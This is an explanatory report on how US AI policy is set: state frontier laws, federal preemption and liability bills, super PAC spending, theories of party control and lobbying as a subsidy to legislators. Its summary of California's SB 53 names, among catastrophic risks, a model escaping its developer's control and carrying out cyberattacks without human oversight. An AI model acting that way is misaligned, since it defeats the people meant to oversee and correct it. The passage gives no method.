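# How AI policy positions are set and enforced among legislators and their coalitions

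## The rules in dispute, the actors and the ways to reach a legislator

The US Congress can pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for the whole country, and each of the fifty states can pass its own. Anyone who wants a particular AI law, or wants none, therefore has to deal with legislators in many places at once. Companies, donors, advocacy groups, party leaders, governors and the president all try to influence who wins office, what the winners think about AI and how they vote.

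States have done most of the legislating so far. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws that states enacted in the first half of that year. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law at the start of December 2026, but its membership is about to change. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

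### The four disputes

Most of the conflict is over what safety duties the developers of the most capable models should have, who pays when an AI system causes harm, who may buy and house the computing power behind these systems, and whether federal law should override state law.

Frontier AI rules are laws aimed at developers of the most capable models, and California's law is the usual template. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological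 or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Legislators who accept this template still disagree about who should check the developer's work. California asks large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

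Any such law needs a test for which models are at the frontier. Legislators have mostly chosen compute, the computing power used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days of nonstop running to reach it. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

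California then divides the developers above that line by revenue. Those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year have the full set of duties. Smaller ones must provide a basic report on each model, report incidents, be truthful about risk and protect whistleblowers, but the civil penalty in the frontier chapter does not apply to them.

A compute threshold usually lets a developer work out before training begins whether the law will apply. But it measures the computing power used in training, which is only a proxy for danger. The Legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

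Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under the state's frontier AI law, up to $1 million per violation, and people injured by a model cannot sue under it. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would let them sue. It would class AI systems as products, and according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could then face suits for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Durbin argues that the prospect of a lawsuit will make companies design for safety. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association whose members would have more cases to bring, endorses the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill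 Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

Governments can also control compute directly, by regulating chip exports and data-centre construction. In Congress the debate is mostly about China. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying top-end chips or using them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that the outgoing Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favoured adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. State legislators deal more with electricity prices, water and tax breaks. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on data-centre development in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. A legislator's view on chips or data centres therefore does not reliably predict their view on safety duties.

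Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter, affects the value of a victory in the states. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as California. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. That version would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. Under a floor, state laws more protective than the federal one survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

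*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel at which Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued for a consistent national standard. He said conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most. That argument fits age-verification and consumer laws better than frontier rules, which don't apply to companies below the compute threshold. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected on the same panel to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

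### Who takes part

AI companies and their investors bring the most new money but disagree with one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fund Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants one light federal framework. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave half of the $80 million that Scripps News (2026) reported for Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more oversight. Safety advocates are researchers, nonprofits and donors who worry about catastrophic harm from advanced models and press for frontier AI rules. Labour unions focus on jobs and working conditions, and their members vote and canvass. Religious and family groups focus on children, a concern both parties share. By Brennen's count, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had enacted laws on companion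 chatbots or similar products that year by July 2026.

Party leaders in a legislature control its timetable and much of its committee system. The president can sign or veto federal bills, issue orders to agencies and press legislators in his own party, including state legislators. Governors can sign or veto state bills, and some take a position on national policy when they do. When JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed inaction in Washington on politicians "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

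### Elections and the money in them

A legislator's career usually starts with a primary, in which voters choose a party's nominee. Primaries tend to draw fewer voters than general elections, and the candidates share a party label, so advertising can do more to shape how voters see a little-known candidate. Outside groups can recruit or endorse candidates, or pay for advertisements. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money there did more to build name recognition and shape candidates' approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which cites TechCrunch. Groups can use the same tools in the general election between the parties' nominees, but party loyalty settles many of those races.

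The usual vehicle for election advertising is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces these committees to 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections and another case, *SpeechNow*, allowed committees to pool such money. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees may give to a super PAC, but foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law. An AI company with a federal contract therefore cannot give to a super PAC,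 although its executives can give as individuals.

Super PACs make independent expenditures. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines these as spending that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified candidate, without the cooperation or request of any candidate, campaign or party. The candidate an advertisement helps has no formal say over its content.

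Social welfare nonprofits are also called 501(c)(4) groups, after a section of the tax code. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets them make lobbying their primary activity and do some election work, as long as the election work is not primary. They do not have to reveal their donors, according to the Alliance for Justice's *Primer on Social Welfare Organizations* (2018). Unions and trade associations may also lobby without limit and campaign as a secondary activity, but charities may not campaign at all.

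Donors can combine these forms. If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own donors may remain undisclosed. Federal filings therefore show what a network spent, and on whom, more reliably than they show where its money came from.

### From a bill to a law

A legislator can introduce a bill, which normally goes first to a committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act both to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space and Technology on the day its sponsors introduced it. Committee members can hold hearings, rewrite the text, or let a bill die by not acting on it. Lobbyists' detailed work matters at this stage, when they testify, supply wording and brief the few members who will decide. California's law changed considerably between committee and signature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer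 Protection Committee considered a version that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. An analysis for the California Legislature also lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Legislators can also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Jeffries, whom Democrats expect to make Speaker in January 2027, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

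A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, where the whole chamber votes. Party leaders largely decide which proposals get that time, a power political scientists call agenda control. They can also attach a proposal to a bill that has to pass, as supporters of chip controls hope to do with the defence bill. Many floor votes are roll calls, which record each legislator's choice by name. Outside groups can publicise these votes or cite them in the next campaign, but they have no such record for bills that never reach the floor.

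Once both chambers have passed the same bill (Nebraska has only one chamber), it goes to the president or the governor. Lobbying continues up to the signature. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. A veto can lead to a new bill on different terms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, convened a group of experts, and a year later signed a less strict law that followed from their report.

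### Selection, persuasion and discipline

Suppose an industry group spends money in a legislator's district, and a year later she votes against an audit requirement. The roll call alone doesn't show which of four explanations is right. The group may have helped her beat someone who would have voted for the requirement, which is selection. Its lobbyists may have convinced her that no competent auditors exist yet, which is persuasion. She may have been disciplined, meaning that she still favours audits but expected an attack in her next primary, or trouble with her party's leaders, if she voted for them. Or the money may have done nothing, and the group backed her because she already opposed audits.

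Selection, persuasion and discipline each require different evidence. Evidence of selection requires a contest between candidates who differed on AI, in which the spending could plausibly have changed the result. Win counts are weak evidence of selection. Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) notes that plenty of them ran in safe seats and that many had little record on AI. Persuasion should appear as a change in one person's stated views, preferably without a threat. Discipline should appear as a gap between what legislators say they believe and what they do. It is probably the hardest of the three to detect, because a threat that works early enough stops anyone from introducing the bill.

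A single act can also aim at more than one of these effects. In an attempt at selection, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's frontier law, in a congressional primary that he lost in June 2026. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that the network also wanted to "intimidate" other lawmakers out of acting on AI safety, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats her remarks. Her reading is plausible, but she is an opponent, and intent to frighten legislators does not show that any of them changed a vote.

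Fiefia's experience in Utah illustrates most of this path. His bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had no dissenters in a House committee but died in the Senate; Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. He was not persuaded, and he was deterred only briefly. In June he signed a letter against a federal freeze on state AI laws and beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the bill back. The Utah Senate's reasons are less clear. Senators may have concluded from the White House letter that the bill was bad, or taken it as a warning that they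 would lose the administration's goodwill if they passed it. The published sequence of events fits both explanations.

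## Two theories of who controls a party

A warning like the White House letter to Utah only works if the people behind it can affect a legislator's future. Political scientists disagree about who usually has that power. In one theory, politicians built the parties and run them for their own purposes, while interest groups bargain with them from outside. In the other, interest groups and activists are the party, and they picked most of its politicians.

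Who controls a party should affect how an AI company spends its money. The company should court leaders and committee chairs if politicians are in control, but join a party's coalition and help choose its nominees if groups are.

### Parties as tools of politicians

The politician-centred theory starts from a puzzle about legislatures. Thomas Schwartz devised the standard example and John Aldrich developed it in *Why Parties?*. Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *A Theory of Political Parties*, retell it before making the case for groups. Three legislators, A, B and C, each sponsor a bill that benefits their own district and costs the other two:

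| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bill X (A's) | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Bill Y (B's) | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Bill Z (C's) | −1 | −1 | 3 |

If each legislator considers only the effect on their own district, every bill fails two to one and everyone gets 0. If all three bills pass, each legislator gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A and B can do better by agreeing to pass X and Y and vote down Z. Each gets 3 − 1 = 2, while C loses 1 on each bill that passes and ends up at −2. Schwartz calls an agreement like this, which holds across many votes, a long coalition.

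The agreement is fragile because C can gain by luring A away. If A and C passed X and Z instead, and C gave A 1 of its gain, A would get 3 and C would get 1. McCarty and Schickler (2018) point out in *On the Theory of Parties* that such an offer is generally available when legislators bargain over several issues. Legislators usually solve this problem by giving party leaders enough power to penalize defection.

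Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that party leaders hold their coalition together by giving floor time to proposals their members agree on and holding back those that would split them. The resulting laws give the party label a meaning, which helps members win re-election because voters find it hard to follow individual legislators. A Speaker whose members disagree about audits for AI developers would have a reason to keep an audit bill off the floor, even if it had enough votes from both parties to pass.

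Aldrich extends the argument beyond the legislature. He argues that politicians also need help winning elections and building careers, and he calls the major party "the creature of the politicians". In his account, activists pull candidates away from the centre, but office-seekers still lead the party.

### Parties as coalitions of groups

Kathleen Bawn, Martin Cohen, David Karol, Seth Masket, Hans Noel and John Zaller reverse these roles. They define a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who want to capture government and use it for their own goals, which may be selfish or idealistic. The basic unit is the policy demander, an organised group or activist that enters politics to get a particular policy.

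They explain the logic with an invented country about to elect its first president. Shepherds want a tariff on imported wool, and they could probably elect one of their own because few voters think about tariffs. Teachers want new schools and could outspend the shepherds, but realise that a joint candidate would have a better chance. Clergy and coffee growers join for the same reason. The groups then bargain. The coffee growers, for example, settle for a two-lane highway because a four-lane one would need a tax rise that voters might notice. Their joint candidate campaigns on economic growth and defence, wins easily and delivers what the groups agreed.

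Under the bargain, the clergy get a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. This angers the saloon keepers, who form a rival party with the teachers and coffee growers and elect a charming president. He ignores his sponsors, spends most of the budget on fireworks and wins reelection without their support. After that, the party's groups take much more care to nominate people who have proved their loyalty.

The groups could instead lobby whoever wins. Bawn and colleagues think this works reliably only with officials who already agree, for whom it acts as a legislative subsidy of information and staff work. The groups could also contribute to an incumbent's campaign, but while the official can see whether the money has arrived, the donor can't easily see what it bought. Donors can check roll calls and lists of sponsors, but not how hard a member pushed for an amendment in private, and that effort often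 matters more.

A group is in a much stronger position before the nomination. Several hopefuls need money and volunteers, and none of them holds the office yet, so the group can demand promises or wait for someone with a suitable record. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the article, describes this as buying support one candidate at a time rather than one bill at a time. Advertising is already powerful in a primary, and thin news coverage makes it more so.

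One group acting alone would still elect only a few friends, so groups form a long coalition of their own. Each group backs the coalition's choice in most contests and expects the nominees to support its demands in return. But no combination of groups can guarantee victory in an election, because voters have the final say, whereas two votes out of three always pass a bill in Schwartz's legislature.

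### The electoral blind spot

Voters ought to be a serious obstacle to this plan. According to the median voter theorem, a standard result about two-party competition, both parties should move towards the voter in the middle, because the party closer to that voter wins. The theorem assumes that voters know where the candidates stand.

Bawn and colleagues doubt that they do, and cite a survey from the 2000 election. Seventy-three percent of voters rated George W. Bush as more conservative than Al Gore, while 11 percent rated him as more liberal. If the wrong answers were guesses, about as many of the right ones probably were too, so the researchers subtract 11 from 73 and estimate that 62 percent knew. By the same method, only 42 percent knew that Bush wanted tighter limits on abortion than Gore, and 47 percent knew which party controlled the House.

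The electoral blind spot is the range of policies a party can pursue without voters noticing or reacting. If policies are points on a map, the blind spot is a small circle around the typical voter's favourite. Every position inside the circle sounds reasonable to her, so she chooses between candidates on charisma or the state of the economy. Outside it, she notices that a candidate is too extreme. Each party does best to nominate someone at the point on the circle's edge closest to what its groups want. A nominee nearer the centre would give up some of what those groups want without gaining votes, and one outside the circle would lose to an opponent who stayed inside.

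Legislators can also enlarge the blind spot by bundling unrelated policies into one huge bill, handing unpopular decisions to agencies, or settling the outcome in a vote on the rules for debate, which few constituents will follow. A member can then support a popular amendment that the order of votes already ensures will fail.

In practice no party knows exactly where the circle ends, and news coverage can move the edge. The 2011 version contains a rule for choosing a nominee under this uncertainty. A party has two possible candidates: Mr Echo, a moderate, and Ms Choice, a radical who is firmly committed to the groups' goals. The rule uses four quantities:

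- U_E is the value to the party's groups of having Echo in office.
- U_C is the value to them of having Choice in office, which is higher than U_E.
- p_E is the probability that Echo would win the general election.
- p_C is the probability that Choice would win it.

A win for the other party counts as 0. Nominating Echo is therefore worth p_E × U_E on average, and nominating Choice is worth p_C × U_C. The party picks the moderate when p_C × U_C is less than p_E × U_E, or equivalently when

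U_C / U_E < p_E / p_C

The left side measures how much more the radical is worth once in office, and the right side measures how much more electable the moderate is.

In a hypothetical case, let U_C = 10, U_E = 7, p_E = 0.55 and p_C = 0.45. Then U_C/U_E is about 1.43 and p_E/p_C is about 1.22. The party picks Choice, whose nomination has an expected value of 4.5, compared with 3.85 for Echo.

If voters notice how extreme Choice is and her chance of winning drops to 0.30, the right side rises to about 1.83, her nomination is worth only 3.0, and the party picks Echo. The party switches to Echo when her chance falls below 0.385. If her chance falls from 0.45 but stays above 0.385, voters' disapproval makes her less likely to win the election, but the party still nominates her.

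The radical has a much bigger advantage in safe seats. If Echo would win 95 percent of the time and Choice 93 percent, the right side is only about 1.02, so the party picks Choice if she is worth even 3 percent more to its groups than Echo. Bawn and colleagues note that most legislative seats in the United States are safe for one party.

Groups in the same party can also disagree about the same two people. An AI company might have the values in the first example, while a union that agrees with Echo on nearly everything values him at 9. At the original odds, the company would want Choice and the union would want Echo, by 4.95 to 4.5. The rule describes what a united party would do, not how the company and the union would settle their disagreement.

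### Evidence for the group-centred theory

Some of the best evidence for the group-centred theory concerns who moved first when the parties changed. Studies have found that unions and liberal activists were pressing the Democrats to support civil rights in the 1940s. The Democratic legislators who supported it most in that decade tended to come from districts with many union members, not from those with many African Americans. These findings challenge a well-known earlier account, centred on politicians, in which Edward Carmines and James Stimson trace the parties' exchange of positions on civil rights to decisions that Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater made in 1964.

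Republicans also faced pressure from donors. Joe Martin, the Republican House Speaker in 1947, had some personal sympathy for a fair-employment commission, but he said his party would not create one because the industrialists who funded the party would stop giving. This is unusually direct evidence of discipline, because Martin described a gap between his sympathies and his actions and said donors were the reason for it.

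Abortion provides evidence of selection. In three congressional primaries from the early 1990s that Cohen studied, religious conservatives challenged and beat Republicans who cared mainly about economics. He then looked at about 100 districts and found that an important part of Republican gains in Congress that decade came from replacing non-committal candidates with opponents of abortion.

California's experience with cross-filing, which let candidates run in both parties' primaries from 1914 to 1959, comes closer to an experiment. Most incumbents won both nominations, local parties lost control over who ran, and stable party voting largely disappeared from the legislature. Activists ended cross-filing through a ballot initiative, over legislators' resistance, and party-line voting soon returned. The legislators' resistance to stronger parties is odd if such parties mainly serve politicians.

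Masket also describes a closed meeting in 2003, where the Republican leader in California's Senate promised a primary challenge against any Republican who voted for the Democratic governor's budget. Four Republicans had made deals on the previous budget, and all four lost their political careers. The episode fits both theories, because a party leader made the threat, but he had no formal power over primaries and relied on his ties to local donors and activists.

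Cohen, Noel and Zaller tested the blind spot by comparing congressional districts with media markets. When a district and a market cover the same area, local journalists have good reason to report on the district's one representative. When a market contains ten or twenty districts, each representative gets little attention. In an ordinary midterm, extreme incumbents ran little risk of defeat in either kind of district. In 1994, when Democrats did badly everywhere, extreme Democrats in the best-informed districts had about a 30 percent chance of losing, compared with 3 percent for centrists there, according to the 2011 version. Voters therefore seem to tolerate extreme legislators partly because they don't notice them. The comparison doesn't show that interest groups made those legislators extreme.

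Bawn and colleagues call their evidence plausible but not definitive. They concede that nobody has shown systematically that party control of nominations keeps legislators loyal to the party.

### Objections and replies

McCarty and Schickler accept that groups shape what parties stand for, but they object that the theory understates the power of politicians, voters and party organisations to stop groups from getting what they want.

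It is hard to explain how the groups in a party make joint decisions. A legislature has voting rules, but a coalition of unions, companies and activists has none, and a member can leave for a better offer. Noel argues that political writers combine the groups' separate demands into an ideology, and that a group that leaves the party loses the benefit of belonging to it. Noel finds that the liberal and conservative camps of the 1950s did not match the parties, which later changed to fit them. McCarty and Schickler think this explanation fits Republicans better than Democrats, whom other scholars describe as an alliance of separate groups without a common ideology.

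Politicians also have aims that a group can't screen for when it chooses a nominee. A candidate may sincerely share the group's views and still care more about winning the next election than about the group's long-term goals. Party organisations seem to have similar priorities. La Raja and Schaffner found that in states with fewer legal limits on party fundraising, parties spend their money on winning as many seats as possible, while outside groups prefer more ideological candidates. They also found that legislatures in those states are less polarised, although other researchers have criticised the study.

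Strong state party organisations can restrict groups too. David Mayhew counted 13 states, including New York and Illinois, that still had long-lived, hierarchical party organisations in the 1960s. Unions in those states often had to accept being junior partners. Bawn and colleagues treat political machines as exceptions, and say private interests ran some of them, as railways did in New Hampshire. But Mayhew's list covers much of the Northeast and upper Midwest, which is a large part of the country to treat as an exception.

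Groups in a party can't always rely on the blind spot, because if they want something most voters dislike, the other party has a reason to tell the voters. Steger (2025) revises the theory to allow for this in *Rent-Seeking Political Parties, Competition, and Information*. In the revised theory, a party can do more for its own coalition when elections are less competitive, voters know less and the party stays united. By the same reasoning, voters are least likely to hear about an AI policy when influential groups in both parties want it.

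The theory's most visible failures have been in presidential nominations. From 1980 to 2008, the candidate with the most endorsements from party figures before the first contest won nine of twelve nominations. But Barack Obama won in 2008 with just over 10 percent of those endorsements, and Donald Trump won in 2016 with little support from his party's established leaders. Bawn and colleagues reply that Obama had quiet backing from senators who feared retribution from Hillary Clinton. After Trump's win, four of the same scholars argued that new political media, a surge in early money and sharper conflict between factions had made it harder for insiders to agree on a candidate.

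McCarty and Schickler answer that new media and early money were not among the original theory's stated limits, and that the theory has no threshold for how much factional conflict is too much for insiders to settle. They also doubt the money explanation, because Mitt Romney raised over $30 million more than John McCain early in the 2008 race and still lost to him. It is also unclear whether endorsements cause victories, since many Republicans openly said in 2016 that they were withholding endorsements because of candidates' poor poll numbers.

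These are strong objections to the theory as an account of presidential nominations, but they matter less for Congress and state legislatures. McCarty and Schickler themselves suggest that groups may coordinate more easily where voters have less information, and a House primary gets far less coverage than a presidential one.

### How parties change position

Karol gives politicians a larger role than the joint article does. Karol (2009), in *Party Position Change in American Politics*, treats parties as coalitions of groups with intense preferences, but coalitions that politicians manage. He identifies three ways in which a party changes its position:

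- In coalition maintenance, a group that already belongs to the party changes its preferences and the politicians follow. Trade policy is his main example.
- In coalition group incorporation, the party adopts the demands of a group it is bringing in, as happened with abortion and gun control.
- In coalition expansion, politicians experiment with a "groupless" issue, one on which no organised group is pressing them, to broaden their support.

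According to Karol, incumbents who adapt account for much more of this change than scholars had recognised. A party could change its position on developer liability while all its members kept their seats, so a study that measured influence over AI policy only by primary results would miss the change. Evidence that members adapted would not, by itself, show whether they had been persuaded or disciplined.

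### Groups that stay outside the parties

Not every policy demander joins a party. The 2011 version acknowledges this and gives two examples, the elderly and AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby that works with both parties. It does not settle on an explanation, but it calls such groups unusual and cites a study of interest-group networks. The study found that most groups follow party lines when they endorse or fund candidates, but less so when they support particular bills.

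AI companies might have good reasons to imitate AIPAC. McCarty and Schickler recall older research in which farmers, business and veterans were the most effective at turning their priorities into policy because they had a strong foothold in both parties. A group tied to one party has more say in it, but suffers when that party loses power, and its allies may take it for granted. An AI company that dealt only with Republicans could lose much of its influence in Congress whenever Democrats held both chambers. But if the company stays outside both coalitions, nobody in either one owes it support when its demands conflict with those of a member group.

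### Four predictions for AI

Many familiar facts fit both theories. Strong legislative leaders, for instance, would be useful to ambitious politicians and to policy demanders alike. The group-centred theory is easier to test through four predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

1. **Groups will choose candidates for their commitment on AI.** They should spend most in primaries for open, safe seats and favour people with a record or clear promises on the subject. If the money goes mainly to incumbents and likely winners whatever their views on AI, the donors are probably buying access to politicians they don't control.

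2. **Legislators will depart furthest from public opinion on the parts of AI policy that voters hear least about.** They should move back towards voters once an issue gets heavy coverage, at least in competitive seats. The prediction fails if obscure provisions match public opinion as closely as famous ones do.

3. **Groups will move before their party does.** A union, business lobby or religious organisation should take a firm position on AI, or join the coalition, before most of the party's legislators adopt that position. If leaders pick a side first and the groups follow, Aldrich's account fits better.

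4. **Party-line voting on AI will be strongest where groups have most control over nominations.** Legislators who can win without those groups should cross party lines more often. If party unity depends instead on how tightly leaders control the agenda, whoever controls nominations, that would favour Cox and McCubbins.

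## How legislators come to hold a position on AI

Interest groups can choose candidates for their commitment on AI only if the candidates have one. Most legislators in office when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 had probably never needed a view on AI. They have since formed one with help from staff, colleagues, lobbyists and nonprofits, and some have gone on to sponsor bills.

### The first briefing

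In Congress, an AI proposal usually reaches a member through a staffer. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small social welfare nonprofit that lobbied for binding safety rules, focused on these staffers. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, describes half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people who handled AI policy in the House and Senate. Many had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. CAIP also ran panels on topics that staffers already followed, such as AI and music, mainly to meet people it didn't yet know. Staffers often asked what another group thought of a proposal, because most offices want to support bills with a good chance of passing.

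Green-Lowe had reason to present CAIP's work favorably in his 2025 appeal for donations. He counts 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with about six full-time staff on average. He also says three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, including changes to keep safety officials financially independent. None of the bills passed, and the claim is hard to check because he doesn't name the offices.

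His example of Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, is easier to assess. CAIP endorsed Kean, who had pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and some of his wording echoed CAIP's candidate survey. He apparently picked up the group's language, but he had made his pledge before he wrote the letter, so the letter is weak evidence that CAIP changed his mind.

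### Stories and expert information

A field experiment gives better evidence on what gets a legislator's attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, which contained a story, expert information or, as the control, background on the think tank, and framed AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Each email also invited the legislator to a webinar.

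Schiff and Schiff (2024) recorded whether anyone clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, even though the subject is technical. They also report that the ethical and economic messages did equally well, and that this held in both parties.

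The percentages are relative increases. If 5 percent of offices had responded to the control email, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 6.7 percent. A click shows attention rather than agreement, and a staffer may have made it. The study took place before ChatGPT's release, and no opposing lobbyist was countering the emails.

Attention and support can even move in opposite directions. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Adam Zelizer came closer to testing positions directly, though on other subjects. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills drawn at random from a set of 16, so he could compare their positions on bills with and without a briefing. The Niskanen Center,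 a think tank that interviewed him, presents his research as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Studies going back to the 1960s have found that lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, they should spend most of their time on undecided legislators instead. Lobbying doesn't look much like buying votes either. One careful study of farm bills found that agricultural groups gained votes by increasing their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990, which seems far too little to buy a vote.

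*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains both patterns with a model of how a legislator's office divides its effort. To influence policy, the office must draft amendments, negotiate and find votes. It has limited time and staff to divide among several issues, some of which matter more to the legislator than others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, so they can do part of this work with less effort than her staff can. They give her policy analysis, intelligence about what other legislators are planning, and labour. This help lets her do more to advance her existing preferences without changing them.

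Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a month and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist saves the staff 20 hours by writing a speech they would otherwise have written. If the office divides the freed time as it divides the rest, 4 of those hours go to AI and 16 to everything else. In an office that already spent 60 hours on AI, 12 of the 20 freed hours would go to it. Lobbyists therefore have reason to give the most help to their strongest allies.

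Hall and Deardorff think lobbying more often resembles a matching grant, in which the office has to contribute too. Suppose the lobbyist offers an hour of work for every hour the first office spends on AI. If the office still spends 20 hours, AI gets 40, so the same 20 hours of help add 20 hours of work on AI instead of 4. The legislator may then consider AI such a good use of staff time that she moves people off other issues.

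Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists will favour committee chairs and party leaders, because an hour of their effort achieves more, and that nonprofits with no money or votes to offer will still get meetings with sympathetic offices. It also predicts that lobbyists will leave opponents alone and seldom approach uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help. They should try to persuade a legislator only when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely to decide the matter and the result is in doubt. Hall and Deardorff argue that these conditions seldom occur together.

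In this model, a contribution mostly buys access to allies, which leads to more work on a shared cause. A study that measured only changed votes would therefore underestimate the effect of lobbying.

### How well AI fits the model

The subsidy should be especially valuable on AI, because few offices employ anyone who can judge whether a compute threshold or an audit standard would work, while a developer's lobbyists can consult its engineers. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, similarly argues that government agencies' influence over Congress's agenda depends on the gap between their capacity and that of the committees. Lobbyists can also keep helping after a law passes. Hall and Miler (2008) argue in *What Happens After the Alarm?* that lobbyists subsidise legislators who want to challenge an agency's decisions.

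The email experiment fits the matching-grant version. Offices in well-staffed, professional legislatures engaged more, although less-equipped ones presumably needed the information more. An office can't make much use of a briefing that nobody has time to read. Offices in states with less AI policy experience also engaged more, which suggests that outside help is most welcome early on.

AI fits Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model less well in two other respects. The model takes legislators' preferences as given, but many of the staffers CAIP met had no view on catastrophic risk. CAIP briefed them anyway, usually when no vote was approaching. The most likely explanation is that safety groups had too few allies to subsidise, so they first had to find some or persuade people to become allies.

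The model also assumes that a legislator can tell whether a lobbyist shares her aims. Hall and Deardorff think this is rarely difficult, since most groups' interests are public and a reputation for lying can ruin a lobbyist. Judging a lobbyist's aims is harder when the disagreement is over a technical definition in a bill. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, says AI lobbyists went from state to state and sometimes told different people different things.

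### Where bill text comes from

In California, an outside organisation can be a bill's official sponsor, which usually means it proposed the bill and helped write it. The legislator who introduces the bill is its author. Senator Scott Wiener was the author of the state's frontier AI law, and its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project. Encode is a youth-led group that works on AI safety in Congress and the states.

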